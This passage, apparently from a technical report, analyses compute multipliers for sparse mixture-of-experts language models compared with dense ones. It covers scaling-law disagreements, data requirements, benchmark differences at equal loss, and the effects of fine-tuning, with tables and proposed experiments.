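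| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Months for a multiplier of 2 | Months for a multiplier of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 11 | 29 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2.8 | 8 | 21 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | 7 | 17 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 12 |

Suppose the sparse models in a sample are a year newer than the dense ones on average, and their raw advantage is a factor of 12. If yearly progress accounts for a factor of 6, a factor of 2 is left for sparsity, but if it accounts for only 2.1, the remainder is 5.7. The disagreement about yearly progress is therefore large enough to explain the whole dispute over the size of the correction.

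The rates also measure somewhat different things. Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1 is for developers who use more compute each year, and they attribute most of the gain to methods that help more at larger scales. They suggest that the gain at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold over the whole period, or 1.3 times a year. They also cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill, who argued that a correlation between models' compute and their efficiency can bias such estimates, perhaps by a factor of ten over the decade.

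*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise rejects the standard model, in which capability is compute multiplied by an efficiency term, because algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. A regression with a single date coefficient has the same problem, since it assumes that progress helps models of every size equally. If new methods help large models most, and most sparse models are both new and large, the estimated effect of sparsity may include gains that came from those methods.

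Reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering, also complicate the prediction. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the shift to reasoning improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is more than most estimates of the gain from sparsity. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute used to run them. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so a regression on recent models would need a term for reasoning as well.

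### Wrong and missing compute figures

The regression also needs the right FLOP count for each sparse model. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times parameters times tokens. Their figure for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, is 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times what its active parameters give, so they appear to have used total parameters. Such a mistake would reverse the result of a test of sparsity's effect, because a model with a true multiplier of 6 would look about a third as efficient as a dense one.

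It also affects one of their main findings, that compute drives progress at the frontier. They attribute 88% of the performance of their latest top model, GPT-4.5, to compute, but its FLOP figure comes from a third party's estimates of its size and training data. When they leave out models with such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 becomes the top model, and compute accounts for 1.5 log-odds of its improvement over Llama 2 70B. If FLOP were calculated from active parameters and the slope stayed the same, compute would account for only about 0.5.

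The sample of 809 models is also less informative than its size suggests, because many of them are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one sparse model provide little more evidence about sparsity than the original does. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which appear in 770 entries on the leaderboard they used.

A researcher would have to guess the compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, because the developers don't publish it and often don't say how sparse the models are. A useful test would have to rely on open-weight models. It would calculate compute from active parameters and include each base model only once. It would work best with developers that released sparse and dense models at about the same time and trained them on similar data.

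## Why the scaling studies disagree about large models

The early studies found that the compute multiplier halves over the range they measured, while the later ones found that it grows by 8 to 50% for each tenfold increase in compute. The usual explanation is that the early teams trained every model on the same number of tokens. That probably explains their extrapolations to very large models, but it accounts for only part of the decline they measured.

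The studies already disagree about small models. The table compares the multipliers from Clark and colleagues' law for 64 experts with those from Tian and colleagues' formula, at the same compute and share of active experts. The formula values are for a granularity of 2, the coarsest Tian and colleagues tested.

| Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Clark and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
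|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 8,700 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 130 million | 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 100 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The early law gives the smallest models twice the advantage that the later formula does, but gives the largest models only 60% of the later formula's value. Clark and colleagues used experts four times wider than those used to calculate the formula's values. Extending the formula to experts of that width lowers all three values, but they still rise with compute. Expert size can therefore help explain why the two studies report different multipliers, but not why the multiplier falls with compute in the early law and rises in the later formula.

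### Did a fixed token count cause the decline?

Tian and colleagues' explanation, which they call a hypothesis, is that a fixed dataset leaves sparse models undertrained. Their formulas for the best split between model size and data allow a rough test. By these formulas, the best sparse model at 10²¹ FLOP trains on about 104 billion tokens. Clark and colleagues' largest models in the main sweep used about that much compute and trained on 130 billion tokens, so by this estimate they had enough data.

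The result for Meta's models is similar. Excluding recomputation, the sparse models at the upper end of Meta's comparison used about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. The formula gives an optimum of about 340 billion tokens for that much compute, and the models were trained on 300 billion. Loss changes so little near the optimum that a shortfall of this size should barely raise it. Both early teams used sparser designs than the one the formula was based on, and sparser models need more data, so some undertraining is possible, but it would have to be severe to halve the multiplier.

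Training every model on the same number of tokens could also overstate the advantage of small sparse models over dense ones. If long training helps sparse models more than dense ones, a 15-million-parameter model trained on 8,700 tokens per parameter will show an unusually large benefit from experts.

Clark and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained 15-million-parameter models for four times as long, on half a trillion tokens. The loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for a model with 512 experts, widening the gap by 0.02. At that point on the dense curve, lowering the loss by 0.02 takes about 8% more parameters. Across the main sweep, tokens per parameter fell 87-fold, or a little over three quarterings. If each quartering reduces the sparse models' multiplier by 8%, it should shrink by a factor of 1.3 over the sweep. For the router used in this test, with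 512 experts, it shrank by a factor of about 3.6.

That estimate relies on one tiny model, and the effect may be stronger in larger models, for which data is scarcer. Still, the estimate suggests that the token count explains less than half of the measured decline.

Tian and colleagues also cite Ling-mini-beta's slow start as evidence, but Clark and colleagues' results are a reason to treat it cautiously. At the same number of tokens, the benefit of adding experts differed between runs of different planned lengths, because the runs were at different points in their learning-rate schedules. The middle of a long run is therefore a poor substitute for a complete short run.

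The fixed-token explanation is much stronger for the cutoffs, the sizes at which Clark and colleagues' law predicts that routing stops helping. A model trained on 130 billion tokens would get only 1.6 tokens per active parameter at the lowest cutoff, 83 billion active parameters, and 0.14 at the highest, 937 billion. No developer would train such a model today, and Clark and colleagues tied the cutoffs to their token count, so their law is poor evidence that sparsity stops helping in large models trained on enough data.

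### Batch size, routing and the dense curve

Clark and colleagues used the same batch size for every model, 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. Tian and colleagues found that the best batch size for sparse models grows as compute to the power 0.36. Their formula gives about 620,000 tokens for the compute used by Clark and colleagues' smallest models and 3.1 million for the largest. So the batch size was close to ideal for the smallest models but about six times too small for the largest. With 512 experts, each expert received only about 1,000 tokens per training step.

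This is a promising explanation, because the handicap grows with model size and is greater for sparse models. But the formula comes from models near the optimal split between size and data, whereas most of Clark and colleagues' models were far from it.

Studies also disagree about which batch size suits sparse models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures*, found that sparse models work best with smaller batches and higher learning rates than dense models at the same loss. Their models have eight experts and use three per token, so they are much less sparse than Tian and colleagues' models. Tian and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models at equal compute rather than equal loss. These differences may be enough to explain the disagreement, but no one has tested this experimentally.

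Better routing is unlikely to explain why sparse models' advantage grew with scale in Tian and colleagues' study but declined in Clark and colleagues'. Routing quality does matter. When Tian and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps experts evenly loaded, the loss rose and the best design shifted to fewer, larger experts. Clark and colleagues also capped each expert at twice its average share of tokens during training, and tokens beyond that limit skipped the layer. But Tian and colleagues used an ordinary router with a standard balancing penalty, and there is little reason to think it was better than S-BASE, the best of Clark and colleagues' three routing methods.

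A poorly chosen architecture is not a good explanation either. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* reports that, across more than 670 sparse models trained with 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the range of designs with nearly optimal loss widened as compute increased. If that holds generally, an untuned design hurts a small model more than a large one, which would make the multiplier rise with scale.

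Another possible cause is the formula that Clark and colleagues used for dense models. It includes no minimum loss, so it implies that each doubling of model size lowers the loss by the same percentage. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, each doubling on a fixed dataset lowers the loss by a smaller percentage than the one before.

This can make a constant multiplier appear to shrink. Suppose that 64 experts always had the same effect as quadrupling the parameters. With 130 billion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants then imply that the experts lower the loss by 9.8% at 130 million active parameters and by 5.2% at 1.3 billion. Converting those percentages with Clark and colleagues' dense exponent gives multipliers of 3.8 and 2.0, although the true multiplier is 4 in both cases. That fall is steeper than the one in Clark and colleagues' published law, from 4.4 to 3.0.

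The example doesn't prove that the decline is an artefact, since a straight line fits their six dense models reasonably well. But their law matches the sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters and 64 experts to a dense model of 3.9 billion, three times the size of the largest dense model in the sweep. The multiplier at the top of the range therefore depends on how the dense curve continues beyond the measured models. Tian and colleagues also used power laws without a floor, but in their case the omission would tend to hide growth in the multiplier, so it can't explain the growth they found.

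Meta's result is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a fitted dense curve. However, tokens per active parameter fell from about 800 to 50 as the multiplier halved, and Meta did not tune its sparse design. Those two facts may be enough to explain the multiplier's decline, but nobody has repeated the comparison with better settings.

### Sparsity saves compute but not data

Tian and colleagues' finding that sparse models should be trained on more tokens than dense ones matters for large training runs, whatever caused the early decline. The table gives the optimal number of tokens under their formulas and under the formula for sparse models from *Holistic Scaling Laws*.

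| Training compute | Dense, Tian and colleagues | Sparse, Tian and colleagues | Sparse, *Holistic Scaling Laws* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 22 billion | 34 billion | 31 billion |
| 10²² FLOP | 180 billion | 323 billion | 250 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.3 trillion | 9.6 trillion | 5.9 trillion |

According to the first two columns, the best sparse model uses 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model at 10²² FLOP and 2.2 times as many at 10²⁵. The loss curves in *Parameters vs FLOPs* show a similar shift. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best dense model has roughly 2.9 billion parameters, while the best model with 95% of its experts inactive has about 1.3 billion active parameters. The same compute trains the sparse model on about 128 billion tokens instead of 57 billion.

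These comparisons hold compute equal, so the sparse model also reaches a lower loss. To reach the same loss, a sparse model needs less compute than a dense one but about as much training text. For the design behind Tian and colleagues' token formula, their multiplier at 10²² FLOP is 3.6, so the matching dense model needs 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. Its optimal dataset is 324 billion tokens, compared with 323 billion for the sparse model. The same calculation at 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP also gives sparse and dense datasets within 3% of each other.

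Wang and colleagues concluded instead that sparse models use data more efficiently. In their fits, the optimal number of tokens grows with compute to the power 0.410 for sparse models and 0.493 for dense ones, so sparse models need relatively less data as budgets grow. They put the improvement in data use at 16.37%, which equals the relative difference between their exponents for optimal model size, 0.590 for sparse models and 0.507 for dense ones. The figure therefore describes how the best split of compute between model size and data changes with scale, not how many tokens a sparse model saves.

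Their exponent is 0.410, compared with 0.456 in *Holistic Scaling Laws* and 0.491 in Tian and colleagues' fit. Between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the difference between the lowest and highest exponents changes the recommended number of tokens by a factor of 2.5. The bottom row of the table is therefore much less certain than the top one. The studies used different text and different degrees of sparsity, either of which could change the exponent.

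If the first two columns are right, sparse models run out of text at a smaller compute budget than dense models. With 10 trillion tokens available, the optimal dataset exceeds the supply at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for sparse models and 6.5 × 10²⁵ for dense ones. A developer with more compute than the budget for its type of model has to either repeat text, which hurt Li and colleagues' models on tests of knowledge, or increase the number of active parameters and train on the same text.

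Growing the model on fixed text recreates the conditions of the early studies. If adding experts has the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by a fixed factor, the multiplier stays the same, because a dense model larger by that factor still matches the sparse one on the same data, but the gap in loss shrinks. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, experts equivalent to six times the parameters lower the loss by 0.074 at 10 billion active parameters and by 0.034 at 100 billion. If experts instead help less as the model grows, as Clark and colleagues concluded, the multiplier falls too.

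In Tian and colleagues' experiments on the activation ratio, sparse models kept an advantage over dense models even when both saw the same amount of text. But those models had over three times their optimal amount of data, so the experiments don't show what happens when data is scarce.

### Extending the growth to 10²⁵ FLOP

Tian and colleagues' multiplier rises from about 7 at 10²² FLOP to about 14.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP for a sparse model with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12. A dense model would take about 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train to match the sparse model at the larger budget.

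That number should not be used as a forecast. Tian and colleagues describe architecture experiments with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and their appendix lists runs of up to 6 × 10²⁰. A budget of 10²⁵ is about 17,000 times even the higher figure. Ling-mini-beta supports the formula at one larger budget, roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but 10²⁵ is still 2,000 times larger. Copying the experiments at 10²⁵ FLOP would also require more than three times the optimal dataset, or at least 29 trillion tokens for the sparse model alone.

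The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumed growth rate. Every row starts from a multiplier of 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is Tian and colleagues' value for this architecture, and applies a different growth rate.

| Source of the rate | Change per tenfold compute | Multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, fixed tokens | −32% | 0.7 |
| No change | 0% | 4.6 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, printed constants | +8% | 7 |
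| Tian and colleagues | +26% | 14.5 |
| *Parameters vs FLOPs* | +25 to +50% | 14 to 35 |

The first row is the least plausible for a modern model, because it assumes that developers never increase the training data. The other rows are all compatible with a multiplier well above 1, but they differ by a factor of more than seven.

The "no change" row has some theoretical support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* derives an upper limit on a sparse model's error from three terms. The first falls as the number of active parameters grows, the second reflects limited data, and the third is a penalty for the many ways a router can assign tokens. With M total experts and k active, the penalty is proportional to k × ln(eM/k), so going from 64 to 384 experts with eight active raises it by only 58%. As long as the penalty stays small, the limit falls with active parameters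 and data at the same rates as for a dense network. The two curves would then be parallel and the multiplier constant.

The theory gives only an upper limit on error, so the real error can fall faster, as the paper's own experiments show. In the formula, adding experts increases the routing penalty, but in small language models with four active experts, going from 16 to 64 experts lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. The paper attributes this to specialization among experts, which the theory doesn't cover. The tests of how error falls with data used at most 800,000 tokens, far too few to support conclusions about large models. The theory makes a constant multiplier a sensible default, but it can't rule out a multiplier that grows.

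Wang and colleagues' scaling law assumes that using a given number of experts has the same effect as multiplying the compute per token by a constant, whatever the model's size. Its size term is A/(N^α × E^γ), where N is the compute per token and E is the number of experts, so the constant for eight experts is 8^(γ/α). They fitted the law to models of 200 and 700 million parameters, and it predicted the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model well. This is a fair test of smooth scaling, but it provides little evidence about whether the benefit of adding experts changes with size, because all the sparse models had eight experts.

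In *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE beyond 50B Parameters*, Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa (2025) extended designs with many small experts to that size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws* cites their work as evidence that sparse models can match or exceed dense scaling with comparable or less active compute. That makes an early cutoff less likely, but telling whether the advantage is growing requires multipliers from at least two compute budgets.

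### The runs that would settle it

A direct test would train the same sparse design at 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP and measure how much compute a dense model needs to match it at each budget. From 4.6 at the lower budget, the multiplier would rise to about 9 at the higher one if Tian and colleagues are right, stay at 4.6 if it doesn't change with compute, and fall to 1.5 if it declines at Clark and colleagues' rate. Dense runs at 1.5, 4.6 and 9 × 10²³ FLOP would cover all three possibilities, and interpolating between them would make a fitted curve unnecessary. These three runs and the larger sparse run would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The sparse run would need about a trillion tokens, no more than Ling-mini-beta used.

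The loss would have to be measured precisely, because under Hoffmann and colleagues' law the dense runs at 4.6 and 9 × 10²³ FLOP would differ by only about 0.025. In Clark and colleagues' repeated runs, changing only the random seed changed the loss by up to 0.01, so the difference should be visible, but a poorly chosen learning rate could hide it. Each architecture would need its own tuned settings and its own best number of tokens. The activation ratio, granularity and router would have to stay the same at both budgets.

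The ratio of total to active parameters would also affect the multiplier. *Holistic Scaling Laws* gives an example of three sparse designs that use nearly identical compute per token but have between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters. If a study's larger sparse model also had a higher ratio, the multiplier might rise only because the design changed.

An experiment that uses less compute could show why the early multipliers fell. A team could repeat Clark and colleagues' sweep, whose largest run took only about 10²¹ FLOP, once with 130 billion tokens for every model and once with a token count that grows with model size. Running each series once with a shared batch size and once with tuned batch sizes would separate the two leading explanations. If the multiplier fell only in the fixed-token series, Tian and colleagues' hypothesis would be right. If it fell only with the shared batch size,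 the cause would be tuning. If it fell in all four series, the early studies would have found a real property of sparse models, at least for experts as large as theirs.

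## Whether equal loss means equal benchmark scores

Most of the compute multipliers so far compare models at equal loss. Forecasters and regulators care about what a model can do, which can differ between pretrained models with the same loss. In Meta's experiments, one sparse model had a multiplier of nearly 7 on Wikipedia text and barely above 1 on mathematics problems. Sparse models do best on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. The studies have conflicting results on whether they fall behind dense models of equal loss on reasoning.

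### What an average over tokens can hide

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens can be predicted without recalling a rare fact or doing a calculation. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation. If a model gives those tokens half the probability it did before, its average loss rises by only 0.0007. It can more than offset that by raising the probability of a tenth of all tokens from 30% to 30.3%. Its loss then improves slightly even though it has become much worse at calculating.

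Sparse and dense models may also reach the same loss in different ways. Adding experts gives a model more room to store facts, and a token that doesn't need a fact can skip the expert that holds it. But extra experts don't increase the computation each token receives. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can perform on a token, and the active parameters limit how much it can do at each step.

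### Familiar text and unfamiliar text

*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on held-out text from the six English datasets that Meta used for training and on the Pile, whose 22 subsets range from computer code to film subtitles. On the held-out text, the sparse models matched dense models trained with 8 to 16 times more compute, but on the Pile the factor was only 2 to 4.

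The two kinds of text also differ in how the multiplier changes with scale. The next table shows the results of applying Meta's interpolation method to the published perplexities.

| Compute of the dense model | Multiplier, text like the training data | Multiplier, the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 ZFLOP | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 7.1 ZFLOP | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 17.1 ZFLOP | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| 32.7 ZFLOP | 9.9 | 2.1 |

The halving that Meta reported, which is some of the best evidence that sparsity's advantage shrinks, comes from the Pile. On familiar text, the advantage does not decline steadily. The peak of 14.4 is probably too high, because it depends mostly on a 52-billion-parameter sparse model that Meta trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The dense model in that row used dropout, and leaving it out helped slightly at small sizes.

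Part of the advantage on familiar text may come from memorized passages. The training data contained 112 billion tokens and each model trained on 300 billion, so the average passage was repeated almost three times. Wikipedia articles are in both the training data and the Pile. From the second-largest sparse model to the largest, perplexity fell by 23% on the Pile's Wikipedia text but by only 10% on its scientific preprints. For the dense models with the same widths and depths, it fell by about 20% on both.

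The sparse model with 207 billion parameters, which took 4.5 ZFLOP to train, shows the spread most clearly because its results fall between those of dense models on most tests. The table lists its multipliers, calculated by the same method, with zero-shot benchmarks in the last five rows.

| Test | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 6.9 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 5.8 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 2.8 |
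| Scientific preprints | 2.3 |
| Mathematics problems (DM Mathematics) | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 4.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 3.8 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap from a news article) | 1.7 |
| StoryCloze (choosing the end of a story) | 1.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 1.4 |

The benchmark figures are rough. A one-point error in the WinoGrande score could put its multiplier anywhere from 1.1 to 1.8. The same error in the HellaSwag score would still leave its multiplier above 3, so the gap between the two multipliers is unlikely to be noise.

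Mathematics problems are the extreme case. Meta's largest sparse model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, reached a perplexity of 7.63 on them, close to the 7.66 of the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model. The sparse model used 22.3 ZFLOP, while by interpolation a dense model would need only about 18.5 ZFLOP to reach 7.63, so the multiplier is 0.83. Meta's researchers point out that this text is very unlike the models' training data. The result could therefore reflect unfamiliarity as much as any difficulty with mathematics.

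Worked examples in the prompt also shrink the sparse model's compute advantage. The Meta researchers gave their models 50 to 100 examples on three benchmarks (WinoGrande, StoryCloze and OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions) and averaged the scores over 25 random selections of examples. The examples raised the largest sparse model's average by 2.3 points to 70.1, and the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model's by 3.6 points to 69.3. On these three benchmarks, the sparse model's multiplier is about 1.4 without examples and 0.95 with them. The weights are identical in both cases, so adding examples to the prompt was enough to remove the advantage.

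### A limit that extra experts cannot lift

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical account of why sparsity might help memory more than reasoning. In its reasoning task, the model reads a list of links between points in a graph and has to decide whether two given points are both linked to some third point.

In a single-layer transformer, attention has to compress information about the graph's links into a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. If the list is too short for the number of points in the graph, attention loses information before any expert receives it, so adding experts cannot recover it.

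A dense model whose width equals the number of points, V, can solve the task. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so a sparse model with K experts and the same total parameters is only V/√K wide. Once K exceeds roughly (log N)², where N is the length of the input, the sparse model is too narrow to solve the task.

This theorem matters less when models are compared at equal compute. A dense model as narrow as the sparse one would fail too, because the limit applies to whatever follows attention. The theorem favours dense models only at equal total parameters, where the dense model does far more arithmetic on each token. It also covers only one-layer models that answer immediately, whereas real models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps.

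The memory task is to attach arbitrary yes-or-no labels to n random sequences. There are 2ⁿ possible ways to label them, so a dense model needs on the order of n parameters to be able to store any of them, and it uses all of those parameters every time. In a sparse model, the router can divide the sequences among K experts, each of which stores about n/K labels. The router needs about K × m weights, where m is the width, so

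active parameters ≈ n/K + K × m

if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The sum is smallest when K = √(n/m), and it is then proportional to √(nm). For a billion sequences and a width of 1,000, that means about a thousand experts and a few million active parameters, compared with around a billion for the dense model.

Jelassi and colleagues tested both ideas on small transformers with 12 layers. In the first test, models memorised invented phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million entries. The researchers recorded the largest book on which each model got more than 90% of numbers right. A model's total parameter count predicted this size, regardless of how many parameters were active. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

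In the second test, models trained on a million graphs and then had to find the shortest path between two points in new 50-point graphs. Extra experts did not reliably help, and active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters. These tests isolate each skill, but they are artificial, and predicting ordinary text draws on both.

### Pretrained models with the same loss

Jelassi and colleagues also pretrained larger models, with 20 layers and 8 to 256 experts, on about 63 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. At equal total parameters, sparse models roughly matched dense ones on questions about facts and did worse on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. A sparse model uses much less compute than a dense one of the same total size, so it would be surprising if it did as well on everything, although people often cite this result as evidence that sparse models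 are bad at reasoning.

The comparison at equal perplexity is more relevant to the multiplier, and its result is milder. The sparse models did better than the dense models on factual questions and about as well on commonsense and mathematics. If this holds in general, a multiplier measured from loss is about right for reasoning and too low for factual knowledge.

The Apple team made a similar comparison in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, giving models a few worked examples for each task. On most language-understanding, commonsense and knowledge tasks, models with the same pretraining loss made about the same number of errors, however sparse they were. But on the reading comprehension tasks SQuAD and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage, sparser models did somewhat worse than denser ones with equal loss.

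Unlike Jelassi and colleagues, the Apple team found no extra advantage for sparse models on knowledge. The choice of tests may explain the difference. Apple tested knowledge with TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Jelassi and colleagues used TriviaQA and similar tests of particular facts, where scores depend much more directly on how many facts a model has stored.

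The Apple researchers suspect that sparser models fall behind on reading comprehension because they do less computation per token, but they have not confirmed this. They add that the gap might close with more training compute, since the best number of active parameters rises with it.

### When extra experts make mathematics worse

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models with 16 layers, 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 experts active per token. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. Adding experts barely changes training compute when the number of active parameters and the number of tokens are fixed.

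Adding experts always lowered the training loss and improved results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. But on GSM8K and its harder variant, GSM-Plus, performance improved only up to a point and then got worse while the training loss kept falling. Sparser models were still better at mathematics among those with few active parameters, but denser models were better among those with many. The researchers also trained a separate set of models mostly on Python code and saw the same reversal on HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of writing short programs.

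At equal training loss, models that ran more experts per token did better on the mathematics tests. This contradicts the rough tie that Jelassi and colleagues found in *Mixture of Parrots*, possibly because the two studies used different amounts of data per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for their dataset means a model with about 6 billion parameters. Judging by its dimensions, their widest model with 128 experts has about 52 billion parameters, or 2.4 tokens per parameter. The largest sparse model in *Mixture of Parrots* has about 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, so those experiments stopped near the peak.

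If that explanation is right, the decline is largely due to a shortage of data. The fixed token count that complicates the early scaling studies is also a problem here. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more training text could shift the best design towards sparser models, even for reasoning. A data shortage would not explain the whole decline, though, because models with more active experts did better on reasoning even at the same number of tokens per total parameter.

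Training settings, like sparsity, can also make models with equal loss differ in ability. When Nakamura and colleagues varied the learning rate and the initial weights, they saw differences in mathematics performance much like those that sparsity causes. Someone comparing one sparse and one dense model at equal loss could therefore mistake an effect of training settings for an effect of architecture.

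Ling-mini-beta is a useful case because it had plenty of data, about 57 tokens per total parameter, which is well above the level at which Nakamura and colleagues saw mathematics performance suffer. Tian and colleagues found that it scored slightly higher than its dense counterpart on average. But an average over many benchmarks has the same weakness as an average over tokens, because a strong result on factual questions can offset a weak one on multi-step problems. The multiplier of 5 or 6 that this pair supports therefore applies to the benchmarks as a whole and may not hold for a particular one.

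### Whether longer answers make up the difference

Sparse models do less computation on each token, but they can generate more tokens before giving an answer. If a model can spread a calculation over hundreds of written steps, having few active parameters might not matter much.

The Apple team tested this on GSM8K with the Qwen1.5 family, using dense models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and one sparse model. Each prompt contained ten solved problems. The researchers had another language model rewrite those solutions to lengths between about 5 and 100 words, which led the tested models to write shorter or longer answers to match. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with answer length for every model. It rose from 20% to 70% for the largest dense model and from 1% to 5% for the smallest.

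The sparse model gained more per word than the trend for dense models predicts for its number of active parameters. The Apple researchers conclude that sparse models benefit more from extra computation at inference. I put less weight on this result than they do. Larger dense models also gain more per word, and a sparse model usually performs like a dense one with more active parameters, so we would expect the larger gain from its general ability. The test includes only one sparse model and does not match models on loss, so it can't show that longer answers close a gap between models with equal loss.

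Nakamura and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. This raised scores overall, but adding too many experts still lowered them. With more samples, the drop gradually shrank in models with eight active experts and grew in those with two. In a model with 128 experts that had trained with two active, running four at inference sometimes improved single answers, but two remained the best setting with majority voting. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did not remove the drop from adding too many experts.

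They also checked whether the models had overfitted to GSM8K, since the training data included its practice problems and synthetic problems based on them. Models trained without that material showed the same pattern, both for single answers and for votes. The pattern changed somewhat after reinforcement learning, and they don't explain why.

These results are evidence against the idea that more inference compute automatically cancels the disadvantage, but the test is somewhat unfair to sparse models. Every model got 128 attempts, so those with fewer active parameters used less compute. At equal inference compute, Ling-mini-beta could generate at least five tokens for each one from its dense counterpart. Voting on separate attempts also differs from writing one long solution and correcting it along the way. DeepSeek-R1, a sparse model that reasons at length, reached leading results in mathematics,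 so a low active share does not prevent strong reasoning. However, it has no dense counterpart trained on the same data, so its scores can't be used to calculate a multiplier.

### One model, many multipliers

It is hard to assign sparsity one multiplier for knowledge and a lower one for reasoning, because benchmarks don't always fit neatly into either category. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Nakamura and colleagues use it to measure memorisation. In Meta's results, HellaSwag has one of the highest multipliers of any benchmark.

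Results on mathematics are inconsistent. In Du and colleagues' comparisons at equal training time, interpolating between the GSM8K scores of the two larger dense models gives a multiplier of about 0.85 for the sparse model with 64 experts, but about 2.8 for the sparse models with 256 experts in the smaller comparison. The 2.8 is approximate because the two dense models are far apart in compute, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that sparsity never helps with mathematics.

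The multiplier is best treated as a range across tasks, even for a single model at a single budget. Under conditions like those in Nakamura and colleagues' study, a regression across released models would estimate a larger correction for sparsity from TriviaQA scores than from GSM8K scores. Forecasters predicting coding or mathematics ability should estimate the correction on those tasks, because a correction based on general-text loss could be several times too high.

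## Whether the advantage survives fine-tuning and later training

Most of the compute multipliers so far describe pretrained models, but developers nearly always train a model further before releasing it. When Meta's researchers fine-tuned their sparse models in 2021, the models lost their advantage over dense ones and did worse on some tasks than before fine-tuning. The training recipe was mostly responsible, since sparse models have kept an advantage in most later fine-tuning studies. Reinforcement learning caused a separate problem, which researchers have largely solved, but no one has yet measured how reinforcement learning affects the multiplier.

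### Meta's sparse models after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular task. For *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Meta's researchers fine-tuned models separately on each of eight tasks, updating all the weights. The table compares the dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and the sparse one with 207 billion. Their pretraining compute is only roughly matched, at 3.6 ZFLOP for the dense model and 4.5 ZFLOP for the sparse one. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive.

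| Task | Dense, before | Dense, after | Sparse, before | Sparse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 58.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 42.2 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 50.4 |
| PIQA | 74.6 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 49.4 | 67.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| StoryCloze | 76.8 | 93.8 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| BoolQ | 58.7 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 77.5 |
| MNLI | 55.3 | 84.1 | 52.6 | 78.7 |
| SST-2 | 51.6 | 94.8 | 50.9 | 90.3 |
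| Average | 60.4 | 79.1 | 62.0 | 67.4 |

The sparse model scored slightly higher than the dense model before fine-tuning but almost 12 points lower afterward, and its accuracy on WinoGrande fell to chance. Even Meta's smallest dense model, with 125 million parameters, did better after fine-tuning, averaging 71.3. That model used about a thirteenth of the sparse model's pretraining compute, so the sparse model's compute multiplier on this average was below 0.08.

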